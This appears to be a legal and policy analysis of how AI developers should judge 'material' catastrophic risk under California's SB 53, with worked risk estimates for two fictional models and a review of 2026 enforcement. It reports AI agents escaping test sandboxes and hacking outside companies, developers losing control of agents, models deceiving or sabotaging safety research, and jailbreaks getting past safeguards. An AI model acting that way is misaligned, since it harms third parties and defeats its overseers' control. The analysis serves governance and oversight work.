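An assessor should count only safeguards that are in place and have been tested. In July 2026, for example, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against models that work against their developer during large-scale internal use. A safeguard must also address the risk from the activity being assessed. Filters that refuse customers' requests do nothing if thieves copy the model, so the risk from storing the model depends on the company's security.

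Safeguards can also fail during the period that the finding covers. Take the model with a 2% risk without safeguards and 0.1% with them. If there is a one-in-ten chance that someone publishes a reliable way around the filters, and the full risk then applies for the whole year, the overall figure is

(0.1 × 2%) + (0.9 × 0.1%) = 0.29%

or almost three times the figure that assumes the filters hold. OpenAI's governance framework has a place for this, because the company records "reasonably foreseeable conditions" in which its justification for accepting a risk may stop being valid.

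Given the disagreement, it is safest for a developer to publish both figures and say which one supports its conclusion. A bare statement that a model "does not pose a catastrophic risk" could mislead readers if it is true only because of the safeguards. A developer that explained the basis for its statement would find it much easier to show that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

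### What a precautionary rating proves

GPT-5.3-Codex shows how hard a precautionary rating can be to interpret. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" for High, but according to Fortune (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the model was OpenAI's first that "hits" High. OpenAI's lawyers would quote the system card against anyone who used Altman's post to try to prove a catastrophic risk.

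One view is that the rating is an admission, because a party's own statements are generally admissible against it in court and the company knows its model better than anyone else. Altman's post fits this view better than the system card does. But even a company that plainly states its model has reached High admits only to a capability. The unsupervised attack, the scale of the harm and its probability still need proof. A company that says "We cannot rule it out" admits only that it is unsure.

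A careful company might treat any borderline model as dangerous, so a precautionary rating doesn't prove that the model has reached the capability level. The rating can still be evidence of risk, but its weight depends on how likely the company thinks it is that the model has reached the level, and "cannot rule out" can cover very different degrees of doubt. Suppose that a model at the level has a 0.4% yearly chance of causing statutory-scale harm, and a model just below it has a 0.01% chance. If the company thinks it 5% likely that the model has reached the level, the overall risk is about 0.03%. If it thinks it 50% likely, the risk is about 0.2%, or about seven times as high. An assessor who dismissed every precautionary rating would miss that difference, and one who treated every rating as proven would use 0.4% in both cases.

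A third view, that the rating gives the developer notice that it needs to find out more, seems the most defensible. A developer that has told the public it cannot exclude a dangerous capability can no longer reasonably claim that it never considered the possibility. It should then work out which part of the level's definition is in doubt and run tests that could settle it. In the meantime, it should estimate the risk both if the model meets the definition and if it does not. With Astra, for example, OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding in less than four weeks. A company that left a model in the doubtful category for a year without further tests would find it harder to defend a statement that the risk was immaterial.

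In the securities case *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a drug company argued that it did not have to disclose reports that its cold remedy had destroyed some users' sense of smell, because the reports were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court refused to make statistical significance the test for materiality, since investors and doctors act on weaker evidence. By analogy, a lack of "definitive evidence" does not by itself make a risk immaterial.

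The main reason not to go further and treat the rating as an admission is that, if caution created legal liability, developers would have an incentive to wait for proof before applying safeguards, write vaguer capability levels or avoid tests that might produce awkward results. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code bars plaintiffs from using a defendant's repairs after an accident to prove negligence, partly because allowing this would discourage repairs. The analogy supports leniency, but it is limited because the section applies after an event, while a capability rating usually comes before any harm, and courts can still admit evidence of repairs for other purposes.

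But if a precautionary rating could never count against a developer, companies would have a reason to call every rating precautionary and never confirm one. SB 813, a separate California law on voluntary AI audits, offers a workable compromise. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes an audit under that law as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a company's liability if someone later sues it. The legislature has not written this rule for capability ratings, but it would suit them well. The good-faith exception in SB 53 also reduces the danger to cautious companies, since a developer that states its doubts openly and has reasonable grounds for them does not violate the ban on misleading statements.

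A precautionary rating can have legal effects through the developer's own promises, whether or not it is evidence of a catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging research. The group said a High rating required those safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this interpretation but conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous". The dispute was about what OpenAI had promised to do once it gave the model that rating, so neither side needed to show that the model posed a catastrophic risk.

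## A worked finding for two hypothetical models

Model A and Model B are fictional, and their inputs are illustrative. Their developer treats Model A as having High cyber capability as a precaution. The model passed all of the developer's automated hacking tests but completed none of ten simulated attacks on defended networks. The developer has found that Model B reaches the Critical level because it discovered and exploited unknown flaws in a current browser and a current operating system without human direction. The two models' positions are roughly those of GPT-6 Sol and Astra, respectively, but the numbers are not estimates for those models. The developer is about to release both models to the public with safeguards and must decide what to write about catastrophic risk in each transparency report.

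### One formula for both models

The calculation starts with how often attacks above the legal threshold already happen. It then narrows this down to the attacks that the model would add and that the law would count:

Added yearly rate = base rate of statutory-scale incidents × share of capable attackers using the model × relative rise in their success × share of misuse that gets past safeguards × share of attacks the model runs without meaningful human oversight

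Yearly probability = 1 − e^(−added yearly rate)

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of incidents a year | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Share of capable attackers using the model | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Relative rise in their success | 0.5 | 3 |
| Share of misuse that gets past safeguards | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of attacks without meaningful human oversight | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Yearly probability** | **0.03%** | **1.3%** |
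| **Yearly probability with no safeguards** | **0.3%** | **12.6%** |

Model A would add 0.0003 incidents a year, or about one chance in 3,300, and Model B would add 0.0135, or about one chance in 75. Anterola and colleagues similarly separate the harm attackers would do without AI from the harm AI adds, so that their estimates depend on both the model and the terms of its release.

The base rate is the earlier figure of 0.29 a year, rounded up, which counts lost business as property loss. Counting only the clearest property losses lowers the rate to 0.12 and the results to 0.012% for Model A and 0.54% for Model B.

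"Capable attackers" are those who could already cause an incident of this size. Many of them work for governments, and some may not want an American company to see what they are doing. But a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's model in 2025, so a share of zero would be hard to defend.

The third input is a relative rise, so a value of 3 means three extra successes for every one before, or four times as many in total. For comparison, the median expert's answers in Halstead and Righetti's worm survey imply a rise of about 3.2 for a model that anyone could download without safeguards. Model A's 0.5 is an average, because nobody knows whether the model is truly High. The developer thinks there is a 40% chance that it is, which would mean a rise of 1.1, and a 60% chance that it is not, which would mean a rise of 0.1. The average is (0.4 × 1.1) + (0.6 × 0.1) = 0.5.

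This input covers only extra successes, so it leaves out attacks that would have succeeded anyway but that the model now carries out instead of a person. That fits the legislature's focus on marginal risk. An assessor who thought those attacks should count would add 1 to the relative rise, which would bring Model A to 0.09% and Model B to 1.8%.

The safeguards input should not come straight from a refusal rate, which is measured per request. OpenAI found that Astra, without help from its other safeguards, refused 91.5% of a set of adversarial cyber prompts, which would give an input of 0.085. That could be too low, because if each try had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried 20 times would get through at least once 83% of the time. It could also be too high, because an attack needs many useful answers and the developer may restrict the account after the first few suspicious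 requests.

Tests of whole attacks on the safeguards are better evidence. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and none found one in Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found some jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company then added mitigations. Those searches had an advantage over real attackers because they had access to the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies. An attacker might also take over the account of a vetted user who has fewer restrictions, which OpenAI includes in its threat model.

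The last input depends on law as well as technology. Model A gets 0.1 because it rarely finishes an attack by itself. Model B gets 0.5 because it could run most attacks alone, but many users would still choose targets and check progress. If a court decided that choosing the target alone counted as meaningful supervision, Model B's share could fall far below 0.5 without any change in the model.

### Which inputs change the verdict

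The formula multiplies its inputs, so halving any one of them halves the added rate. The inputs the assessor knows least about therefore matter most. The table varies one input at a time across an illustrative range.

| Input | Range | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.12 to 0.7 | 0.012% to 0.07% | 0.54% to 3.1% |
| Share of capable attackers using the model | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.015% to 0.09% | 0.45% to 2.7% |
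| Relative rise in success | A: 0.1 to 2; B: 1 to 6 | 0.006% to 0.12% | 0.45% to 2.7% |
| Share that gets past safeguards | 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.003% to 0.15% | 0.13% to 6.5% |
| Share without meaningful oversight | 0.05 to 0.9 | 0.015% to 0.27% | 0.13% to 2.4% |

A 0.1% yearly chance can serve as a rough dividing line, as it is probably material on the more moderate readings of the word. No single change takes Model B below that line, but two favourable changes together would. If safeguards stopped 99% of misuse and people supervised 95% of attacks, its risk would fall to about 0.014%. Model A starts below the line, but any one of three changes would take it above. A finding of "not material" for Model A is therefore easier to overturn than a finding of "material" for Model B, even though Model A is much less dangerous.

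The developer should spend its next testing budget on safeguards and on how often the model acts alone. Another hacking benchmark could narrow the range for the relative rise, but for Model B that range is already narrower than the ranges for those two inputs.

The inputs could also all be wrong at once. Suppose each range for Model B is a 90% interval of a lognormal distribution and the inputs vary independently. The yearly probability then has a 90% range of roughly 0.015% to 4.5%. Its median is about 0.26%, but its average is about 1% because a few combinations of inputs give much higher probabilities. The average is the better figure for a finding because it is the overall chance of an incident given the assessor's uncertainty. A developer that published only the median would understate that chance by a factor of about four.

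### What each reading of "material" would conclude

| Reading | Model A, 0.03% | Model B, 1.3% |
|---|---|---|
| More than trivial | Arguable | Material |
| Enough to matter to a reasonable person's decision | Probably not material | Material |
| Probability weighed against magnitude | Probably not material | Material |
| A substantial likelihood that the harm will happen | Not material | Not material |

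If an incident above the threshold costs $4.7 billion on average, as in the earlier power-law example, the expected loss is about $1.4 million a year from Model A and $63 million from Model B. A critic could still point out that Model A's risk is three times the limit US nuclear regulators aim for on the risk of reactor core damage.

Model B's risk would not be material only on the strictest reading, which has little support in the statute. Model A's result depends more on whether safeguards count. Without them, its risk is 0.3%, which is probably material on the first three readings.

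### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes people carry out the attacks and that incidents of this kind have happened before, so it gives zero for any kind of attack with a base rate of zero. OpenAI uses three catastrophic scenarios to assess Astra: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems with multibillion-dollar consequences. Worms and thefts have already cost more than $1 billion, but none of the five attacks behind the base rate was aimed at industrial controls.

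The same problem affects the casualty threshold, which no cyberattack is known to have reached. An assessor can instead use a base rate of 0.18 a year, the upper limit consistent with 17 years without such an event. Model B's added chance of a mass-casualty incident is then at most about 0.8% a year, given the other inputs.

A model could also use the same flaw against many companies at once, so a break-in that used to cost one company $300,000 could cost $1.5 billion across 5,000 companies. The formula accounts for more frequent success but not for larger damage. In the earlier power-law example, doubling the damage from every attack also doubles the number of attacks above $1 billion, so leaving out damage could matter as much as the rise in success. Murray and colleagues, whose models do include damage, found that it contributed to the added risk along with the other factors.

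The formula also does not cover attacks that a model starts without a human attacker. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model behind the July break-in was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. No outside attacker was using it, so the formula's second input and its result would both have been zero.

This risk needs its own calculation. Take a developer whose model performs 10 million long tasks a year, and assume that it starts an attack on an outsider in one task per million. If monitoring misses a tenth of those attacks, and one in 1,000 of the missed attacks passes the threshold, the added rate is

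10,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.001

or about 0.1% a year. That is small compared with Model B's 1.3%, but it would more than quadruple Model A's total. The one-in-a-million figure is also very hard to verify. When OpenAI simulated 50,319 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Sol, it flagged 42 cases of misbehaviour at severity level 3 or higher and none at level 4. With no cases in a sample of that size, the true rate of level 4 behaviour could still be as high as one in 17,000, about 60 times the assumed rate of attacks.

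Theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would remove all the developer's safeguards. If there were a 1% chance that thieves would publish Model B's weights at the start of the year, the overall risk would rise from 1.34% to about 1.45%. A 10% chance would raise it to about 2.5%. A thief who kept the model private would add less risk, since fewer attackers would have it. OpenAI encrypts Astra's saved copies and restricts access to them, partly to guard against theft.

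### Two written findings

As enacted, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lets a developer redact details of a finding to protect trade secrets, public safety or its own cybersecurity. The developer must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. It must also report the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The two findings below are short enough for a transparency report.

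**Model A**

> Releasing Model A with its current safeguards does not pose a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. An attack causing more than $1 billion in property loss is foreseeable, but the risk that this model will cause one is too small to be material. We treat the model as High in cyber as a precaution. It passed our automated tests, but it completed none of ten simulated attacks on defended networks in an outside laboratory's tests. We estimate a 0.03% yearly chance that it carries out an attack of that size unsupervised, or 0.3% without safeguards. Theft and attacks that the model starts by itself add about 0.02 percentage points. We assume that 0.3 attacks of that size would happen each year without the model, counting lost business. We also assume that a fifth of capable attackers would use the model, that they would succeed 50% more often with it, that safeguards would stop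 90% of misuse, and that the model would run 10% of attacks alone. Our confidence is low to moderate. The true figure could be ten times higher, and a regulator using the broadest reading of "material" could disagree with us. We will reassess within six months, or sooner if tests confirm the High rating, if the model completes an attack on a defended network, or if someone publishes a reliable way around the safeguards.

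**Model B**

> Releasing Model B poses a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, even with our safeguards. The risk is foreseeable because models have already broken into outside companies without instructions, and human attackers have caused billion-dollar losses. It is material because we estimate that misuse has about a 1.3% chance of causing a catastrophic incident each year, or 12.6% without safeguards. This estimate assumes that 0.3 such incidents a year would happen without the model, counting lost business as damage. It also assumes that 30% of capable attackers would use the model, that they would succeed four times as often, that safeguards would stop 90% of misuse, and that the model would run half of attacks alone. Theft of the model and attacks it starts by itself add about 0.2 percentage points. The model reaches the Critical capability level because it exploited unknown flaws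 in a current browser and operating system without human direction, and an outside laboratory repeated the browser result. We have not tested it against a staffed security team. We limit advanced cyber functions to vetted users, monitor all use and encrypt the weights. We have moderate confidence in the conclusion and low confidence in the exact figure. Better evidence on both safeguards and human supervision could reverse the finding, while a theft, a new jailbreak or wider access would require a higher estimate.

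### Signs of a bad finding

- The only reason for "no catastrophic risk" is that the model is below Critical, or below some other level.
- The risk is "low" or "remote", with no probability and no period of time.
- The finding gives a figure with safeguards but not the figure without them, or the reverse.
- It compares a yearly total of many small losses with the $1 billion threshold for a single incident.
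- The harm it rules out is the developer's "severe harm", not the harm defined in the law.
- The baseline is missing, or changes from a world without AI to a rival's model partway through.
- It is unclear whether the assessors tested the ordinary version, the version for vetted users or the model with all its tools. Jackson and colleagues criticise current cyber thresholds for similar vagueness about what is in scope.
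- It covers customers but leaves out theft and the developer's own use.
- The developer chose its reading of "material" after seeing the estimate.
- No test result or event would lead the developer to reopen it.

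## Who judges the finding

Several people could review the written findings for Model A and Model B, starting with the developer's own staff, but a judge might never do so.

### Review inside the company

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, advises whether a model has reached a capability level and what safeguards it needs. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone they appoint makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for information about the decision, and the board can reverse it.

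According to OpenAI's governance framework, the operating company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for complying with SB 53, and the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees risk for European purposes. Company lawyers run the process for changing the framework, and material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business.

OpenAI also has a binding agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, from its 2025 restructuring. The agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Delaware's attorney general, who also reviewed the restructuring, announced that the committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

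Google's arrangement is similar. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework named three internal bodies that might review the company's plan when a model crossed an alert threshold: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. A model that had reached a critical capability level could go on general release only after a governance body had approved its safety case, the written argument that its safeguards were good enough. On paper, a claim that a model had not reached the level therefore got less scrutiny than a claim that a model's safeguards were good enough.

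Internal reviewers can see unpublished tests and stop a weak finding before anyone relies on it. But they mostly decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable to the company. Model A could pass all these reviews without anyone asking whether a 0.03% yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack is "material".

### Evaluators with access but no legal role

SB 53 requires a large developer to report how much outside evaluators were involved with each model, but the developer can comply by reporting that they weren't involved at all. OpenAI says only that it "may" seek input from external experts.

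Two agreements in late 2026 went further. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, would get roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four organisations that would work inside the company, each on an agreed range of questions: METR, Apollo Research, and two groups that study the inner workings of AI models, Transluce and Goodfire.

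Both companies kept some control over what the public learns. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay could matter for a legal finding, because the transparency report is due by release day and an assessor's criticism might appear weeks later.

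The comparison with bank examiners overstates an evaluator's power, since an examiner reports to an agency that can order the bank to change. An evaluator that disagrees with Anthropic can publish its disagreement or resign. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Department of Commerce, test models by agreement with developers, and they also have no legal power of their own to stop a release.

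Evaluators still matter in law because what they tell the developer affects what it knows. If METR told the developer of Model A that it could not verify the 90% figure for safeguards, and the developer published the figure without mentioning this, a state lawyer would use the warning to argue that the developer's confidence was unreasonable, even though METR has no authority over the finding.

Outsiders can also reveal weaknesses that a system card plays down. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), evaluators such as METR have testified to Congress that many frontier companies mainly rely on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. An assessor estimating the risk from internal use would want to know this.

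### What the attorney general can sue over

SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek penalties from a large developer on four grounds:

- failing to publish or send a required document
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management, or the developer's compliance with its own framework
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to follow its own framework

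Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Nobody else can sue for the penalty. In AGORA's copy of the law, the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer. A smaller frontier developer could therefore break the ban without facing this penalty.

The act's list of violations does not include being wrong about catastrophic risk or releasing a model that poses such a risk. Model B's developer could publish its finding, follow its framework and sell the model without violating the act.

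The law also doesn't assign anyone to check the reasoning. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send it, but it doesn't have to review transparency reports or the confidential summaries of risk from internal use. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It doesn't have to do so for "catastrophic risk".

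### Whether anyone can challenge the inference itself

The only direct way to challenge the reasoning is through the ban on false or misleading statements. The attorney general would have to show that a sentence such as "Model A does not pose a catastrophic risk" was materially false or misleading. The developer could then rely on the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Under California's general rule of evidence, a party must prove the facts behind its defence, so the developer would probably have to prove that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

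A developer is protected only if it actually believed its conclusion (good faith) and a sensible developer with the same evidence could have reached the same one (reasonableness), so a sincere but careless conclusion gets no protection.

No court has yet applied the exception to a risk estimate. The nearest guide is a securities case, *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), in which a company told investors that it believed its contracts were legal. The US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. Such an opinion can still be misleading if the speaker leaves out facts about how they reached it that conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume.

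On that approach, the state would probably lose even if its expert estimated Model A's risk at 0.3% a year, ten times the published figure, because the developer published its inputs and warned that the true figure could be ten times higher. The state would have a much stronger case if the developer's own staff had estimated 0.5% and the company had published only the lower figure. It would also have a good case if the company had written "no catastrophic risk" without doing any analysis, because readers would assume it had done some.

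This gives developers a reason to explain their reasoning, but also a reason to write as little as possible and keep it vague, since vague statements are harder to prove false and vague frameworks are harder to violate. OpenAI's governance framework describes the decision on whether a model has reached a threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". That may accurately describe how experts decide, but a lawyer would struggle to show that OpenAI had departed from it.

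California's Unfair Competition Law might offer another way to sue over an SB 53 violation, since it lets plaintiffs treat a violation of a different statute as an unlawful business practice. SB 53 does not limit remedies under existing law. But a private plaintiff would need to have lost money or property, and a court might decide that the legislature meant to bar all private suits when it reserved the penalty for the attorney general.

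### Incident reports and whistleblowers

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Members of the public can also file reports, which the office may choose to review. Reports must include the reasons the incident qualifies, so the developer has to make a legal judgement before reporting. Under its governance framework, OpenAI itself analyses whether an incident meets the criteria.

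Outsiders see few of these judgements. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* stresses that reporting to the state is not the same as reporting to the public, and that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knows how often developers have not disclosed a model's escape. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but this would not include any incident that a developer wrongly decided not to report.

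An employee who knows how the company reached its finding may be the best check on it. SB 53 protects a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. The employee can report this to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If a dismissed employee shows that reporting the concern contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

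The definition of "covered employee" includes only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happened to see the company's risk spreadsheet would not qualify, although an older section of the Labor Code still protects employees who report violations of the law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late amendments to the bill for narrowing who is protected. The criticism seems right for employees who want to report a danger rather than a violation. SB 53 permits a company to release a dangerous model, so they may have no violation to report.

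### New York's office and the EU's AI Office

New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Governor Hochul announced in December 2025 that it would create an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish yearly reports. Developers will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so its staff may be more used to questioning a company's risk estimates than staff at an emergency-management agency, but they will have to apply the same undefined term, "material".

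The European Union comes closest to letting an official overrule the developer's inference. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce it, and can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

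OpenAI's procedures reflect the difference. The company promises to update the report for a model subject to the EU act if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the model's risk no longer holds. It also decides every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report. Its governance framework contains no matching promise for models covered only by California's law.

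### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High in cyber, and added safeguards against people who might misuse it. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that the company delayed full access for developers, who could have automated the model at scale, and limited riskier cyber uses to vetted security professionals.

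The Midas Project complained about a different requirement in the Preparedness Framework, for safeguards that stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the group argued that the High rating triggered this requirement and that OpenAI released the model without meeting it. If so, OpenAI departed from a published commitment, which is punishable under SB 53.

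OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra protections only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy tests, and that its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model.

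Critics disputed both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. The group added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

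OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It also had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cyber, but it treated the model as High as a precaution. The difference is defensible because the model had passed the proxy tests for cyber but not those for autonomy. Still, the company decided how much doubt was enough to call for caution in each case, and it favoured release on autonomy, where it did not yet seem to have the safeguards.

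Two legal questions would also have arisen in court. The first is whether the Preparedness Framework counts under SB 53, since OpenAI identifies its governance framework as the document the law requires. But OpenAI also writes that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices", which would help the state. The second is whether the clarification changed the rule. SB 53 lets developers revise their frameworks, so a company can often lawfully replace a commitment it finds inconvenient, provided that it publishes the change and its reasons.

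Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a breach would be all the more embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of developers. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state does not appear to have sued over the release, and the Midas Project could not bring the case itself, so there is still no public ruling on whose reading was right.

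### Enforcement since the Hugging Face attack

Officials have been much more active since July 2026, but mostly under other laws. California concluded that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. On August 4, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, objecting that the company had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Later that month, Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, noted reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate its inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

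California's investigation went furthest. Attorney General Bonta announced it in September, served a subpoena on September 30 (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026), and sued on November 16. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

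Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. Several of these allegations resemble violations of SB 53. But the laws he cited do not require him to show that anyone faced a catastrophic risk. They also let a court order OpenAI to change its practices, while SB 53's penalty clause does not mention such orders. Their penalties are smaller, however. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so 400 such penalties would equal one maximum fine under SB 53. The state is also asking for restitution and any profits from the alleged violations.

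The suit shows how hard it is for outsiders to check a developer's account. Bonta alleges that OpenAI has told his office of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing, but has publicly disclosed only 27. He also alleges that it answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI has said it is building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring.

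Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and was testing them in a flawed environment. If a court agrees, later assessors will cite the ruling when they argue about SB 53, even though it would concern a different law and a far smaller harm.

### The federal action of June 2026

The federal government has taken models off the market, which no state official can do under these laws. An executive order that June called for a voluntary framework for officials to examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, the Commerce Department nonetheless used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, presumably Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had announced three days earlier. Anthropic returned them to the market on July 1.

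OpenAI had a milder version of the same experience when the government asked it to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 and it agreed. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result works like a licence, despite the executive order's disclaimers.

Export-control law exists to protect national security and foreign policy. It did not require the department to estimate casualties or property losses, or to identify a single incident that the models might contribute to. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules on public comment and court review. Anthropic therefore had no finding of catastrophic risk to rebut and few ways to get a court to review the decision.

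The department may have had good reasons. Officials can hold classified evidence about which foreign hackers want a model and what they would do with it, which a risk model built from public data would miss. An emergency power is also useful when a company has just released something dangerous. But without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the danger was large and fixed in 19 days or small from the start.

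The process that followed has also been opaque. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that officials had briefed selected companies on a review framework, but that the companies still did not know how long a review would take or who would carry it out. The framework relied on an undefined idea of sufficient national risk. In November 2026, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government was still withholding details.

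### What the federal proposals would require someone to prove

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act are bills, while the SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

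Anthropic had circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that, under the bill, the government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the state-law provision because the wording was not precise enough.

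| Regime | Who has to prove what | If nobody proves anything |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The attorney general: a missing document or report, a misleading statement, or a departure from the framework | The model goes on sale |
| Export controls, as in June 2026 | The government makes no public case | The model stays off the market until officials relent |
| FRONTIER Act | The regulator: that the model is dangerous, without binding federal safety standards to measure it against | The model goes on sale |
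| MONITOR Act | The developer: enough to win approval before release | The model waits |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The regulator, to block a model; the developer would also be liable for a model's unintended actions against third parties | The model presumably goes on sale |
| Anthropic's draft | The government: an imminent catastrophic risk, to a court's satisfaction | The model goes on sale |

The last column probably matters most, because the evidence about a new model is nearly always inconclusive. Model B, for example, has an estimated 1.3% yearly chance of a catastrophic incident, with a 90% range of 0.015% to 4.5%. That uncertainty would count against the developer under the MONITOR Act, so Model B might not be approved, but it would count against the government under Anthropic's draft, so Model B would almost certainly stay on sale.

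"Imminent" is a much harder test to meet than "foreseeable and material". SB 53 also uses the word in its 24-hour incident reporting rule, which covers cases where the danger has already begun to unfold. A 1.3% chance spread over a year is not imminent in that sense, and neither is a 10% chance. A government that had to meet this test could act against an attack in progress, but rarely against a capability that might enable one.

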